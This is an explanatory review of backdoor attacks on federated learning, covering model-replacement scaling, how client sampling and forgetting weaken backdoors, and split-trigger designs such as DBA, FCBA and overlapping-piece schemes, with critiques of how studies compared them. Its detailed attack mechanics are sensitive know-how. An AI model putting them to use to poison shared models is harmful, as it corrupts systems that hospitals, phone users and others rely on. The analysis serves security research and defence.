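# Why small backdoor triggers weaken in large-scale federated learning, and how attackers have tried to compensate

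## How a backdoor enters a federated model and why averaging weakens it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners. A central server sends the current model to a group of clients, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, which is the change that training made to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates to produce a new shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method for data such as phone photos and typed messages, which are useful for training but often too private to upload.

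The server receives model updates but not the training data, so it cannot directly check what a client trained on. A few malicious clients can therefore try to plant a backdoor in the shared model, so that it gives an answer of their choice whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and works normally on all other inputs.

*SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) argues that small triggers lose strength in large federations. A larger population can weaken a backdoor by shrinking the weight of each update, by making the server pick malicious clients less often, or by leaving longer stretches of honest training in which the backdoor fades. These effects do not always occur together, and an attacker who overcomes one may still fail because of another.

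### One round, with and without an attacker

In federated averaging, McMahan and colleagues' scheme, the server starts each round by selecting a random fraction of a fixed population of clients. It selects only a fraction because adding more clients brought diminishing returns beyond a certain point. The selected clients train for a few passes over their own data, and the server averages the resulting models, giving more weight to clients with more data.

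Averaging the parameters of neural networks can produce a poor model, as McMahan and colleagues found with two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters. When both models started from the same parameters and trained on separate samples of 600 images, the average did better on the full training set than either model alone. Clients in a federated round always start from the same parameters, so averaging can carry what one client has learned, including a backdoor, into the shared model.

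An attacker might want a model that sorts photos into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, to label every photo with a certain pixel pattern in the corner as "bird". They add the pattern to some of the training photos on a client they control, relabel those photos "bird", and train on them alongside correctly labelled photos without the pattern. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) tried a pixel pattern with this same target label and found that without plenty of ordinary data, the model labelled most inputs "bird" whether or not they had the pattern.

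CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test photos, of which 1,000 show birds. For an attack that targets "bird", the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the other 9,000 photos that the model labels "bird" once the pattern is added. If it labels 7,200 of them "bird", the ASR is 80%. Including the real birds would inflate the ASR, since a model with no backdoor would label most of them "bird" anyway. In one test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attack that had failed completely still scored 10% because a tenth of the images really were birds. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced triggers split among clients, excludes the target class, as does *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review with its own experiments. Feng and colleagues word their definition more loosely, as the percentage of adversarial examples that cause incorrect predictions. Read literally, that would also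 count a triggered car that the model labels "frog".

Clean accuracy is the percentage of the same test photos, without the pattern, that the model classifies correctly. If it gets 8,600 out of 10,000 right, its clean accuracy is 86%. An evaluation needs both clean accuracy and ASR, because a model that labels every photo a bird has an ASR of 100% but is useless, even to the attacker.

To measure persistence, the tester lets only honest clients train after the last malicious update, then repeats the ASR count after a stated number of rounds. If the pattern makes the model label 3,600 of the 9,000 photos as birds after 50 honest-only rounds, persistence at 50 rounds is 40%. Lian and colleagues call success measured while attackers are still sending updates "exposure" rather than persistence. Twelve of the nineteen attack studies they reviewed report no honest-only period.

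The attacker share is the percentage of all clients that are malicious. Feng and colleagues call it the percentage of malicious clients, or PMC. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) lists it as the poisoned model rate. The share in any particular round can differ, because only the clients selected for that round count.

### The weight of one update

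Both Bagdasaryan and colleagues and Feng and colleagues write the server's step as

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G(t))

Here G(t) is the shared model at round t, L_i is the model that client i has trained from it, and L_i − G(t) is that client's update. The sum runs over the clients selected in the round, while n is the number of all clients in the federation, selected or not. The server sets the global learning rate, η, to control how far the shared model moves. Each update therefore has weight η/n in the new model.

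Feng and colleagues set η to 0.1 for all their tasks, which gives one update a weight of 0.001 with 100 clients and 0.00025 with 400. For the average of the local models to replace the shared model outright, η would have to equal n divided by the number of selected clients, which is 10 when ten clients are selected from 100. At η = 0.1, a round moves the shared model 1% of the way towards the average of the ten local models, or 0.25% of the way if the ten are selected from 400.

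As the population grows, the rule weakens malicious and honest updates by the same factor. The balance of their influence within a round does not change, but training as a whole slows down. After a given number of rounds, a backdoor will look weaker, but the model will also have made less progress on its ordinary task. The honest updates that might gradually erase the backdoor are weaker too.

A large federation doesn't have to work like this either. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that training with very many users requires a larger η if local models are to have any effect. In their image experiment, n was 100 and η was 1. In their other experiment, which predicted the next word in Reddit posts, n was about 80,000 and η was 800. The weight of one update, η/n, was therefore about 0.01 in both, although the Reddit experiment had about 800 times as many clients.

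If the server simply averages the updates of the clients it has selected, an update's weight doesn't depend on the total number of clients. With ten selected clients, each update has a weight of 0.1, whether there are 90 other clients or 90 million. Lian and colleagues aggregate updates this way, selecting ten clients out of 100.

The letter n means different things in different papers. For McMahan and colleagues, it is the number of data points, and a client that holds n_k of them has weight n_k/n. Xie and colleagues use a rule that looks identical to the one above, but their n is the number of selected clients, and N is the total number of clients. With ten selected clients and η = 0.1, each update has a weight of 0.01 in a federation of any size. Feng and colleagues use what looks like the same formula, but their n is the total number of clients, so the same η gives a weight ten times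 smaller with 100 clients and forty times smaller with 400.

| Experiment or rule | What n counts | η | Weight of one update | Factor that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, images | all clients (100) | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, words | all clients (about 80,000) | 800 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Xie and colleagues, single-shot attack | selected clients (10) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 |
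| Feng and colleagues, 100 clients | all clients | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Feng and colleagues, 400 clients | all clients | 0.1 | 0.00025 | 4,000 |
| Plain average of ten selected clients | selected clients (10) | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

### Model replacement

The last column of the table comes from an idea that Bagdasaryan and colleagues called model replacement, in a paper first posted in 2018. An attacker who knows that the server will multiply an update by η/n can multiply it by n/η beforehand.

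Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model X and wants it to become the next shared model. Once the current shared model G(t) is close to convergence, the honest updates point in different directions and roughly cancel, so the model changes by about the attacker's update times η/n. If the attacker submits (n/η)(X − G(t)), the server computes G(t) + (η/n)(n/η)(X − G(t)), which equals X. Under the settings of Feng and colleagues, the scaling factor n/η is 1,000 with 100 clients and 4,000 with 400. When the server selects several malicious clients in one round, they split a single scaled update among themselves.

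In tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, one scaled update from a single client immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. Attacks in which each malicious client contributes one update, usually scaled up, are called single-shot attacks. In the same test, training on poisoned data without scaling planted no backdoor. This unscaled attack also got much weaker as the number of clients per round increased, while the scaled attack, known as model replacement, did not depend on that number.

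In repeated attacks over 100 rounds on the image task, attackers who controlled 1% of clients and scaled their updates did as well as attackers who controlled 20% and did not scale. On word prediction, scaling let eight of the 80,000 clients (0.01%) reach a mean backdoor accuracy of 50%. It is unclear how many clients the unscaled attack would need, because the paper's introduction gives 400 (0.5%) while its results section gives 2.5%, which would be 2,000. That is 50 to 250 times as many as with scaling. These results are averages over rounds in which the attackers could still take part, so they measure how well the backdoor works during the attack, not how long it lasts afterward.

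Later papers adapt the factor to their own averaging rule. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) uses the ratio of the data held by all clients in the round to the data held by the attacker. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) assumes a server that averages every client in every round, so the attacker has to overcome division by N, the total number of clients. Xie and colleagues print the factor upside down, as η/N, but use 100 in their experiments. With their ten selected clients, n/η equals 100, whereas η/N would have shrunk the update.

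In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), scaling the malicious weights by 5 and by 10 raised the ASR only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found scaling more effective on word prediction, where backdoor accuracy rose with the factor, was already high below 100, and reached 100% at a factor of 100. These factors are hard to interpret without η and n. A factor of 10 gives full replacement when the server takes a plain average of ten clients, but only a hundredth of full replacement under the rule of Feng and colleagues with 100 clients. A server can also cap the size of each update it accepts. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a server that capped updates and added random noise, with 1,000 clients in the round, the attack remained effective if at least 5% of those clients were malicious, but one malicious client was no longer enough.

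If nothing limits the size of the attacker's update and the attacker scales it by the right factor, model replacement fully offsets the dilution from averaging, whether there are 100 clients or 400. If a single-shot attack under no such limit still does worse in a larger federation, then either its scaling factor is wrong or something other than dilution must be weakening it.

### How often the server selects an attacker

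A malicious client can act only in rounds when the server selects it. If the server draws ten clients at random each round and the attacker controls four out of 100, the chance that all ten are honest is (90 × 89 × 88 × 87)/(100 × 99 × 98 × 97), or 65.2%. At least one malicious client therefore takes part in 34.8% of rounds. If the four malicious clients are among 1,000 instead, the share falls to 3.9%.

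With 40 attackers among 1,000 it is 33.6%, close to its original value. A growing population therefore greatly weakens the attack if the number of attackers is fixed, but hardly at all if their share is fixed. If the server averages only the clients it selects, the average malicious weight per round equals the attacker share, 4% in both cases, regardless of the federation's size. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun et al., 2019) reports a compatible experimental result. On a dataset of handwritten characters divided by writer, with no defences, the attack's performance depended largely on the fraction of clients that were malicious.

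Whether a fair comparison across federation sizes fixes the attacker's share of clients or their number depends on who the attacker is. Someone who infects phones with malware might well control 4% of the clients in both a small federation and a large one, but someone who has bribed four hospitals still controls only four as the federation grows. An experiment on scale should state which quantity it holds fixed, since that choice can determine whether the same attack looks robust or hopeless.

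Infrequent selection hurts an attack more when it depends on several particular clients. If four attackers each hold a different piece of a trigger, the attack is complete only after the server has selected all four at least once. If the server selects ten clients per round, this takes about 20 rounds on average with 100 clients and about 208 with 1,000. By then, many rounds of honest training have passed since the first piece arrived. Feng and colleagues also mention that under random selection, some malicious clients are rarely chosen and so contribute little to the backdoor.

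### Forgetting

A backdoor also fades after it has entered the shared model. Honest clients have no triggered photos labelled "bird" in their data, so their training doesn't reinforce the link between the pattern and the label, and their updates shift the parameters that encode it. Researchers call this forgetting, by analogy with a network that loses its first task when it learns a second.

In the single-shot tests of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, backdoor accuracy peaked immediately after the attack and then declined at a rate that varied considerably. Some of their backdoors responded to a natural feature of the scene rather than an added pattern, and a backdoor for cars in front of a striped wall did better than one for green cars. The researchers suspect that green cars are closer to what appears in honest clients' photos, so honest training overwrites that backdoor sooner. In word prediction,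 backdoors with common trigger sentences faded faster than those with rare ones. Most of that model's parameters represent individual words, and a client changes only the parameters of words that occur in its own data, so honest clients seldom change the parameters for a rare phrase.

Timing also affects how long a backdoor lasts. Over a run of 10,000 rounds, word backdoors planted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. Early in training, the honest clients are all learning the same general patterns, so their updates add up to a large shift in the same direction. Later, each client's update mostly reflects quirks of its own data, which cancel out in the average. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy fell after the attack and then rose again, so a measurement from a single round can overstate or understate the backdoor's persistence.

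Population size makes forgetting worse mainly by lengthening the gaps between malicious updates. Suppose a backdoor keeps 95% of its strength through each honest round. Over a gap of three rounds, typical for four attackers among 100 clients, it keeps 86%. Over a gap of 25 rounds, typical for four among 1,000, it keeps 28%. Real backdoors don't decay at a constant rate, but the example shows why an attack that survives through regular reinforcement can lose most of its strength when the same attackers join a larger federation. Model replacement doesn't prevent this forgetting, because it makes one update count fully in one round but has no effect on the honest rounds that follow.

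Designers of new attacks still treat fading as a problem to solve. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) aims to keep honest users' contributions from affecting the backdoor. *ADCA* (2026) has malicious clients pool their updates to counter what it calls dilution by benign ones.

### Where the size of the trigger comes in

A wider trigger changes the content of the malicious update, but it does not change η/n or the 34.8% chance that an attacker takes part in a round. The trigger's size affects how strong a signal the malicious client can learn from in each poisoned photo, and how much of a pattern the model can respond to at test time.

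The triggers in this literature are small. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the complete trigger that Lian and colleagues use consists of four bars, each four pixels wide and one pixel high. It covers 16 of an image's 784 pixels, and a client that trains on a single bar uses four. Lian and colleagues therefore count trigger pixels separately from the number of malicious updates, the number of poisoned samples and the weight those updates receive. Two attacks can match on those three measures and still differ fourfold in trigger pixels.

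Trigger size and population size could still interact. A weakly learned pattern might fade first when the gaps between malicious updates get longer, in which case small triggers would lose more ASR than large ones as the federation grows. That is plausible, but it does not follow from averaging. Showing it requires at least four measurements, because a small and a large trigger must each be tested in a small and a large federation, with the same attackers throughout. If both triggers lose the same amount of ASR as the federation grows, the trigger's small size does not explain the loss.

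## Splitting a trigger among four clients: the 2020 distributed backdoor attack

In the distributed backdoor attack, or DBA, several malicious clients each train on a different piece of one trigger. The attacker presents the complete trigger only later, on the inputs they want the finished model to misclassify. In 2020, Xie and colleagues reported that DBA succeeded more often and lasted longer than an attack by one client with the complete trigger. They compared several attackers with one, in federations of at most 100 clients. Feng and colleagues warn that returning to DBA in a large federation may reduce performance.

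### How the attack works

Xie and colleagues used three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photos in 200 classes) and LOAN, which holds about 1.8 million records from the lending company Lending Club. They divided each image dataset unevenly among 100 clients, so that different clients held different mixes of classes, and made four of the clients malicious. They divided LOAN among 51 clients, one per US state by the paper's count, and made three malicious. Ten clients took part in each round in the main experiments.

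For images, the complete trigger is four white bars in the upper left corner, two above two, with small gaps between them. Each malicious client gets one bar, which covers 4 pixels on MNIST, 6 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on the larger images of Tiny ImageNet. Together, the four bars cover about 2% of the image in each dataset. The target classes are the digit 2, "bird" and "bullfrog". In LOAN, the trigger sets six of the 91 fields, such as the number of bankruptcies on record, to unusually high values, and each attacker alters two of them.

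No client ever trains on the four bars together, so it isn't obvious that this should work. It probably does because each bar pushes the model partway towards the target class and the pushes add up. When Xie and colleagues examined a handwritten 4, no single bar changed the model's answer, but all four together changed it to a 2. Across the test sets, the complete trigger also had a higher ASR than any one piece, which fits this explanation.

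### The repeated and single-shot results

In the repeated attack, Xie and colleagues included all the malicious clients in every round and filled the remaining places with randomly chosen honest clients. This let them see the difference between the attacks quickly and removed the effect of chance in selecting attackers. On the image datasets, the attackers therefore made up 4% of the population but supplied 40% of the updates in every round. If the server had picked ten of the 100 clients at random, it would have selected all four attackers together about once in 18,700 rounds. Lian and colleagues cite a later benchmark, BackFed, in which DBA was weak under random sampling.

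When the attackers were guaranteed to participate, the split attack had a higher ASR than the single attacker on all four datasets. On MNIST, its ASR also rose faster and ended higher. The advantage held when the researchers replaced the bars with the letters of a logo or with a pair of glasses cut into four parts, and the attack's ASR hardly changed when they varied how evenly the data was spread among clients. The paper plots most of these results as curves without giving the numbers. The results also come from a model under constant attack, so they provide little evidence about how long the backdoor lasts after the attack stops.

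The single-shot attack does test persistence. Each malicious client sent one update, scaled up by a factor of 100 for full model replacement. On MNIST, the four attackers sent theirs in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single attacker sent its update in round 18. Both attacks reached a high ASR. After 50 more rounds, the split attack still had an ASR of 89%, compared with 21% for the single attacker.

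The schedule probably accounts for some of this large gap. The fourth attacker started its training from a model that the other three had already trained to respond to their bars, while the single attacker had to plant its backdoor in one update, in a model that had none.

The single attacker's backdoor generally faded faster on the other datasets too. On CIFAR-10, however, its ASR dropped immediately and then slowly rose again, as in the 2018 tests of model replacement. Xie and colleagues attributed this to the honest clients' high learning rate.

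### What the comparison held equal

Xie and colleagues closely matched the total number of trigger pixels in the two attacks, with the split attack using 96.4% to 99.2% of the single attacker's total, depending on the dataset. They did not match the number of attackers, malicious updates or poisoned images.

A simplified MNIST example, in which each malicious client normally poisons 100 images, shows how these quantities can differ. The last column describes a test from the paper's appendix in which the single attacker sends four updates.

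| | One attacker, complete trigger | Four attackers, one piece each | One attacker, four weaker updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Malicious updates | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoned images | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Trigger pixels per image | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Total trigger pixels | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

In the main comparison, between the first two columns, the split attack gets four times as many updates into the average, trained on four times as many poisoned images. Either difference could raise the ASR even if splitting the trigger had no effect or somewhat lowered it.

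In the appendix test, the single attacker injected as many times as the split attack had clients, with the same total amount of poison as before. Xie and colleagues diluted the poison in two ways, and the choice of method affected which attack did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. When they reduced the proportion of poisoned samples in each update, DBA did better on LOAN and MNIST, but the single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. When they trained each update on a fraction of the client's data and kept the proportion of poison unchanged, DBA lasted longer on all three image datasets.

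Xie and colleagues attribute the single attacker's wins to the more complex networks they used for those two datasets, on which repeated scaling has a larger effect. They also caution that this is "not a totally fair comparison", because one malicious client attacks several times while each DBA client attacks only once. That objection matters if an attacker's main difficulty is getting selected. But a test of whether splitting itself helps should use equal numbers of updates, so the appendix comes closer to a fair test than the headline result does, although the split attack still uses four times as many poisoned images.

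The paper does not test four attackers who all use the complete trigger. Lian and colleagues ran that test in 2026, in a partial replication of the single-shot setting, and attribute DBA's advantage to the four injections rather than to splitting the trigger.

### Where a larger trigger stopped helping

Xie and colleagues also varied the width of the bars in the single-shot attack while keeping everything else fixed. Up to a point, wider bars gave a higher ASR, both immediately after the attack and many rounds later. Beyond that point the ASR leveled off, and the researchers concluded that oversized triggers added little. They don't give the width at which this happened.

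The widest bars tested were about 12 pixels wide on MNIST, 14 on CIFAR-10 and 30 on Tiny ImageNet. At those widths, two bars and the gap between them span almost the full width of the image, so the bars could hardly be wider. Because they were only one or two pixels high, even the largest trigger covered only about 6% of the image. The experiment therefore shows that very wide bars work little better than moderately wide ones, but it did not test a trigger that fills, say, a quarter of the image.

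When the bars were one pixel wide on MNIST, each attacker trained on a single white pixel, and the split attack had a low ASR. The single attacker, who used all four pixels, also did poorly, with its ASR falling below 10% within four rounds. A tiny trigger can therefore fail in a federation of only 100 clients, even when attackers are guaranteed to participate and scale their updates.

The same four clients carried out the attack at every bar width, so wider bars did not need more attackers. Feng and colleagues write that scaling up small triggers requires control of exponentially more clients. If so, the need for more clients must come from how an attack divides its trigger or from the size of the federation, rather than from wider bars. Xie and colleagues also do not describe any loss of clean accuracy from larger triggers.

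They do report losses from pushing the other parts of the attack too far. On Tiny ImageNet, a scaling factor of 110 cut clean accuracy to 2.75% in the attack round, while the simple network used for LOAN lost no clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was above 90% and barely changed once the factor exceeded 40, although larger factors still made the backdoor last longer.

Poisoning too much of the data also did damage. When the attackers on MNIST put the trigger on every training image, the shared model classified every image as "2", giving an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of about 10%. The CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet models had to relearn their ordinary task and recovered after 90 and 40 rounds, respectively.

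### Position, spacing and timing

The trigger's position strongly affected the attack success rate (ASR). Xie and colleagues moved the whole pattern from the upper left corner of the image through the centre to the lower right. On MNIST, the same 16 white pixels gave an ASR after 40 rounds of 91.57% in the upper left corner and 1.45% in the centre. (The paper's text calls these figures "main accuracy", but its argument only makes sense if they are ASRs.) The digit is in the centre, so honest clients keep adjusting the parameters that respond to pixels there, while they have little reason to adjust those that respond to the corner.

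The same pattern appeared on the LOAN dataset, whose features have no spatial layout. A trigger built from fields that the model normally ignores kept an ASR of 85.72% after 20 rounds, while the ASR of one built from important fields had dropped to 0%. The 2018 experiments with green cars and striped walls had given similar results, so trigger size alone is a poor guide to how strong a backdoor will be.

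The gaps between the bars also affected the attack. When the pieces were in the four corners of the image, ASR was low on all three image datasets, both initially and later. Xie and colleagues suspect that the networks, which process an image in small neighbourhoods, could not connect pieces so far apart. With no gap, the attack still worked on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but the backdoor faded sooner. Lian and colleagues, however, found that corner placement favoured the split trigger on CIFAR-10 in tests without scaled updates.

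The timing of the four updates is most relevant to large federations, where attackers may wait a long time for their turns. The attack did poorly when all four clients sent their scaled updates in the same round, because each update was large enough to replace the model by itself and the four together overshot. On MNIST and LOAN, the attack worked best at a certain interval between attackers, and if they waited too long, the model could forget the early pieces before the last one arrived. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, varying the interval from one to 50 rounds made no marked difference.

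That is only partly encouraging for an attacker in a larger federation. If a server picks ten clients at random from 1,000, the last of four attackers is picked an average of 100 rounds after the third, twice the longest interval in the sweep. The sweep also used model replacement to insert each piece of the trigger, which implants it far more strongly than an ordinary update would.

### A stronger trigger only at test time

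In DBA, the trigger that activates the backdoor is four times the size of the piece each malicious client trained on. Shokri Kalisa (2023) explored a related idea, varying brightness instead of size, in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Unmasking the Power of Trigger Intensity in Federated Learning*. Shokri Kalisa had a malicious client train on a faint trigger, then tested the shared model with a brighter version of the same pattern. One motive was that dim light or fog can weaken a trigger in real use, so an attacker benefits from a backdoor that doesn't need the exact brightness used in training.

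The experiments had one malicious client among 1,000, or among 3,000 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. The main trigger was a wave pattern rather than a small patch. In the table, brightness is how strongly the attacker adds the pattern to the image, and 100 is the strongest setting for this trigger. The percentages are backdoor accuracy, the thesis's counterpart to the ASR.

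| Dataset | Trained at 10, tested at 10 | Trained at 10, tested at 100 | Trained at 100, tested at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | below 50% | 100% | below 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 80% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | about 8% | no effective backdoor | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100% | 100% | slight decline |

On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained on a faint pattern responded fully to a bright one, but a backdoor trained on a bright pattern almost completely failed to respond to a faint one. Shokri Kalisa attributes this to a small group of neurons that learn to detect the pattern and respond more strongly when it is brighter, so neurons trained on a bright pattern don't react enough to a faint one.

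The gains were smaller over an ordinary attack that used the same brightness throughout. Final backdoor accuracy rose from about 90% to 100% on CIFAR-10, from 93% to 98% on CIFAR-100, and by about five points on Fashion-MNIST. On Tiny ImageNet, both attacks reached 100%. With a small square as the trigger, the method led by about ten points midway through training on Fashion-MNIST, but both attacks finished at 100%.

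Persistence improved more. After the malicious client stopped, the ordinary backdoor on Fashion-MNIST stayed at or above 50% for 125 rounds, and the one tested with a brighter trigger did so for 173. Shokri Kalisa measured persistence only on Fashion-MNIST, because the CIFAR-10 backdoor showed no sign of fading in the time available and the runs on the other two datasets would have taken weeks.

These experiments hardly test the effect of scale, even though they had 1,000 or 3,000 clients. The malicious client took part on a fixed schedule instead of being selected at random, and the server took a plain average of the ten selected clients' updates, so a larger population did not dilute the attacker's update.

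Brightening the trigger at test time needs no extra clients, but training with a fainter trigger can make the attack easier for a server to detect. On CIFAR-10, malicious updates differed more from honest ones as the training trigger got fainter. The gain from brightening is also limited. On CIFAR-100, a model trained at a brightness of 20 reached 35% when tested at the same level and only about 50% when tested at 100.

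## Giving attackers overlapping or stronger pieces: FCBA and later designs

The full combination backdoor attack (FCBA) gives clients many different mixtures of trigger pieces, rather than the single piece each client trains on in DBA, so it needs far more clients. Other designs need fewer clients. They give a small group of clients overlapping pieces, or replace the plain white bars with patterns that a model should learn more easily.

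### Every combination of pieces

Liu, Zhang and colleagues proposed FCBA in *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) because they found that DBA's backdoor did not last well enough in single-shot attacks. FCBA cuts the trigger into m pieces and gives each malicious client a different combination of them. It excludes the empty combination, which would leave the image unchanged, and the complete trigger, which the attacker uses only on the finished model. Four pieces therefore give 14 combinations.

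| Pieces per client | Combinations | Malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Two | 1+2, 1+3, 1+4, 2+3, 2+4, 3+4 | 6 |
| Three | 1+2+3, 1+2+4, 1+3+4, 2+3+4 | 4 |

Each piece is either in a combination or out of it, so m pieces have 2^m combinations, or 2^m − 2 without the empty and complete ones. Three pieces need six malicious clients, four need 14, five need 30 and nine need 510. With two pieces, two clients get one piece each, which is the same as DBA.

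The number of malicious clients FCBA needs grows exponentially with the number of trigger pieces. Four pieces require 14 malicious clients whether the federation has 100 clients or 100,000, so the share of clients the attacker must control falls as the federation grows. Doubling the width of all four bars leaves the requirement at 14, while adding a fifth bar as a separate piece raises it to 30. Feng and colleagues' claim that scaling up small triggers requires control of exponentially more clients is therefore true of FCBA only if the attacker enlarges the trigger by adding pieces.

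Liu and colleagues advise against a large m because it leaves some clients with tiny patterns that make a weak backdoor. They also suggest choosing m to suit the number of clients the attacker controls, but some clients may be left over. For example, an attacker with 20 clients has enough for four pieces but not five, which leaves six clients without a combination of their own. SADBA, the 2025 attack, removes this restriction by spreading combinations over however many clients the attacker has.

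### Fourteen attackers against four

Liu and colleagues tested FCBA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the 16 most common classes of GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photos. As in the DBA experiments, 100 clients held uneven shares of the data, ten took part in each round and the trigger was four white bars. The target class for GTSRB was "pass by on right".

In this single-shot attack, each of the 14 malicious clients sent one update scaled up by a factor of 100, as DBA's clients had in 2020. FCBA and DBA finished injecting their backdoors in the same round, and 120 rounds of honest training followed.

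| Dataset | FCBA, ASR after 120 honest rounds | DBA, ASR after 120 honest rounds | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 64.6% | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 8.8 |
| GTSRB | 57.8% | 1.0% | 56.8 |

FCBA had a higher ASR than DBA on all three datasets, though its lead on CIFAR-10 was modest. Clean accuracy fell during both attacks and then recovered, faster after FCBA. One weakness is that the paper gives a single ASR for each attack and dataset, with no range over repeated runs. Lian and colleagues point out that split-trigger attacks often either succeed or fail outright, so DBA's 1% on GTSRB could be a typical result or an unlucky run.

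The comparison also uses 14 attackers for FCBA but only four for DBA. Liu and colleagues matched the total number of trigger pixels, as Xie and colleagues had done in 2020, by having the DBA clients poison many more images in each training batch. On MNIST the numbers were as follows.

| | DBA | FCBA |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients, each sending one update | 4 | 14 |
| Poisoned images in a batch of 64 | 21 | 3 |
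| Average number of pieces per poisoned image | 1 | 2 |
| Product of the three rows above | 84 | 84 |

If all the attackers train on the same number of batches, FCBA uses half as many poisoned images as DBA but sends 3.5 times as many scaled updates. More poisoned data therefore cannot explain FCBA's result, but the extra updates could.

Matching the pixels may also have handicapped DBA, because its clients had to poison a third of each batch on MNIST and 28 of every 64 images on GTSRB, where it did worst. In the 2020 experiments, very heavy poisoning damaged the shared model. Liu and colleagues found that the proportion of poisoned images hardly affected ASR, but they tested this for FCBA on MNIST and CIFAR-10, not for DBA on GTSRB.

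### Where the extra persistence comes from

Liu and colleagues recognised that the extra attack rounds might explain the result, so they ran two more versions of DBA over 14 rounds with the same total number of trigger pixels. In one, four clients spread their injections across the rounds. In the other, 14 clients each had a single piece of the trigger and injected once.

Spreading the same poison over more rounds made DBA's backdoor last longer, even with only four clients. Liu and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure helps the shared model retain the pattern. Using 14 clients with single pieces had no consistent effect across the three datasets. They conclude that both the combinations and the additional rounds improve persistence. But they show these results only as curves, so it is unclear how much each contributes, for example to the 34.9 points on MNIST.

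They did not try 14 attackers who all use the complete trigger. Lian and colleagues later did, and found FCBA only slightly ahead.

The proposed reason for FCBA's advantage is that a client with two or three pieces of the trigger trains the model on how they fit together, which DBA's single-piece clients cannot do. To illustrate the difference, Liu and colleagues used t-SNE, which reduces high-dimensional data to a flat map, to plot the network's internal representations of 20 ordinary images of the digit 3 and 20 with the complete trigger. As honest training continued, the two groups gradually merged after DBA but stayed apart after FCBA.

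The t-SNE map is weak evidence for the mechanism. If triggered images still fool the model more often after FCBA, the model must represent them differently from ordinary ones, whatever the reason. Distances on a t-SNE map are also a poor guide to distances in the network itself. The control with 14 single-piece clients is a more direct test of the mechanism.

### What limited FCBA

Liu and colleagues found that the width and position of the bars affected FCBA much as they affected DBA, so using more attackers does not stop the attack from depending on either.

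Attacking before the model had converged lowered ASR on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and slowed the model's progress on its ordinary task. Once the model had converged, the interval between injections made little difference.

FCBA did much worse when clients' data were extremely uneven. In that test on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 100 clients had fewer than 100 images and 13 had more than 1,000. Clean accuracy fell along with ASR, so the model was also learning its main task less well. Data across large populations of phones or hospitals could plausibly be this uneven, and adding clients would not by itself correct it.

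Liu and colleagues chose single-shot attacks because they considered it unrealistic for the server to keep selecting the attackers, as it did in DBA's repeated attack. Their own schedule is not fully realistic either, since all 14 attackers get a turn within a short period, from round 314 to round 340 on CIFAR-10. Lian and colleagues note that the FCBA paper does not report how many attackers the server selected in each round.

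### Overlapping pieces without extra attackers

FCBA is more likely than DBA to deliver every piece of the trigger when some malicious clients are never selected for training. With four pieces, each piece appears in seven of FCBA's 14 combinations, so the attacker can lose any six clients and still deliver every piece. DBA loses a piece if any of its four clients is missing.

SSRDBA, which Yang, Li and colleagues introduced in *A Secret Sharing-Inspired Robust Distributed Backdoor Attack to Federated Learning* (2025), gets some of this redundancy with less overhead. It arranges the pieces in a ring and gives each client several neighbouring ones. According to Lian and colleagues, any n − m + 1 of its clients then cover the whole trigger. This holds if n is the number of pieces, m is the number each client holds, and one client's set starts at each piece. The letters are used differently in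 FCBA, where m is the total number of pieces, and in the averaging rule, where n is the number of clients in the federation or the round.

Under this reading, the rule holds because each piece belongs to m clients and goes missing only if all m are absent. If n − m + 1 clients take part, only m − 1 are absent, so at least one holder of every piece is present. Lian and colleagues tested the case with four clients and two pieces each. The first client holds pieces 1 and 2, the second 2 and 3, the third 3 and 4, and the fourth 4 and 1. Any three clients cover the trigger, and so do the first and third or the second and fourth.

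| Design with a four-piece trigger | Malicious clients | Pieces per client | Clients that guarantee full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBA | 4 | 1 | All 4 |
| Ring of overlapping pairs | 4 | 2 | Any 3 |
| Ring of overlapping triples | 4 | 3 | Any 2 |
| FCBA | 14 | 1 to 3 | Any 8 |

Suppose each of four attackers has an independent 70% chance of taking part before the attack ends. DBA needs all four to deliver the complete set of pieces, which happens 24% of the time. If each attacker instead carries an overlapping pair of pieces, the chance rises to 74%. This could matter a great deal in a large federation, where attackers wait longer for a turn.

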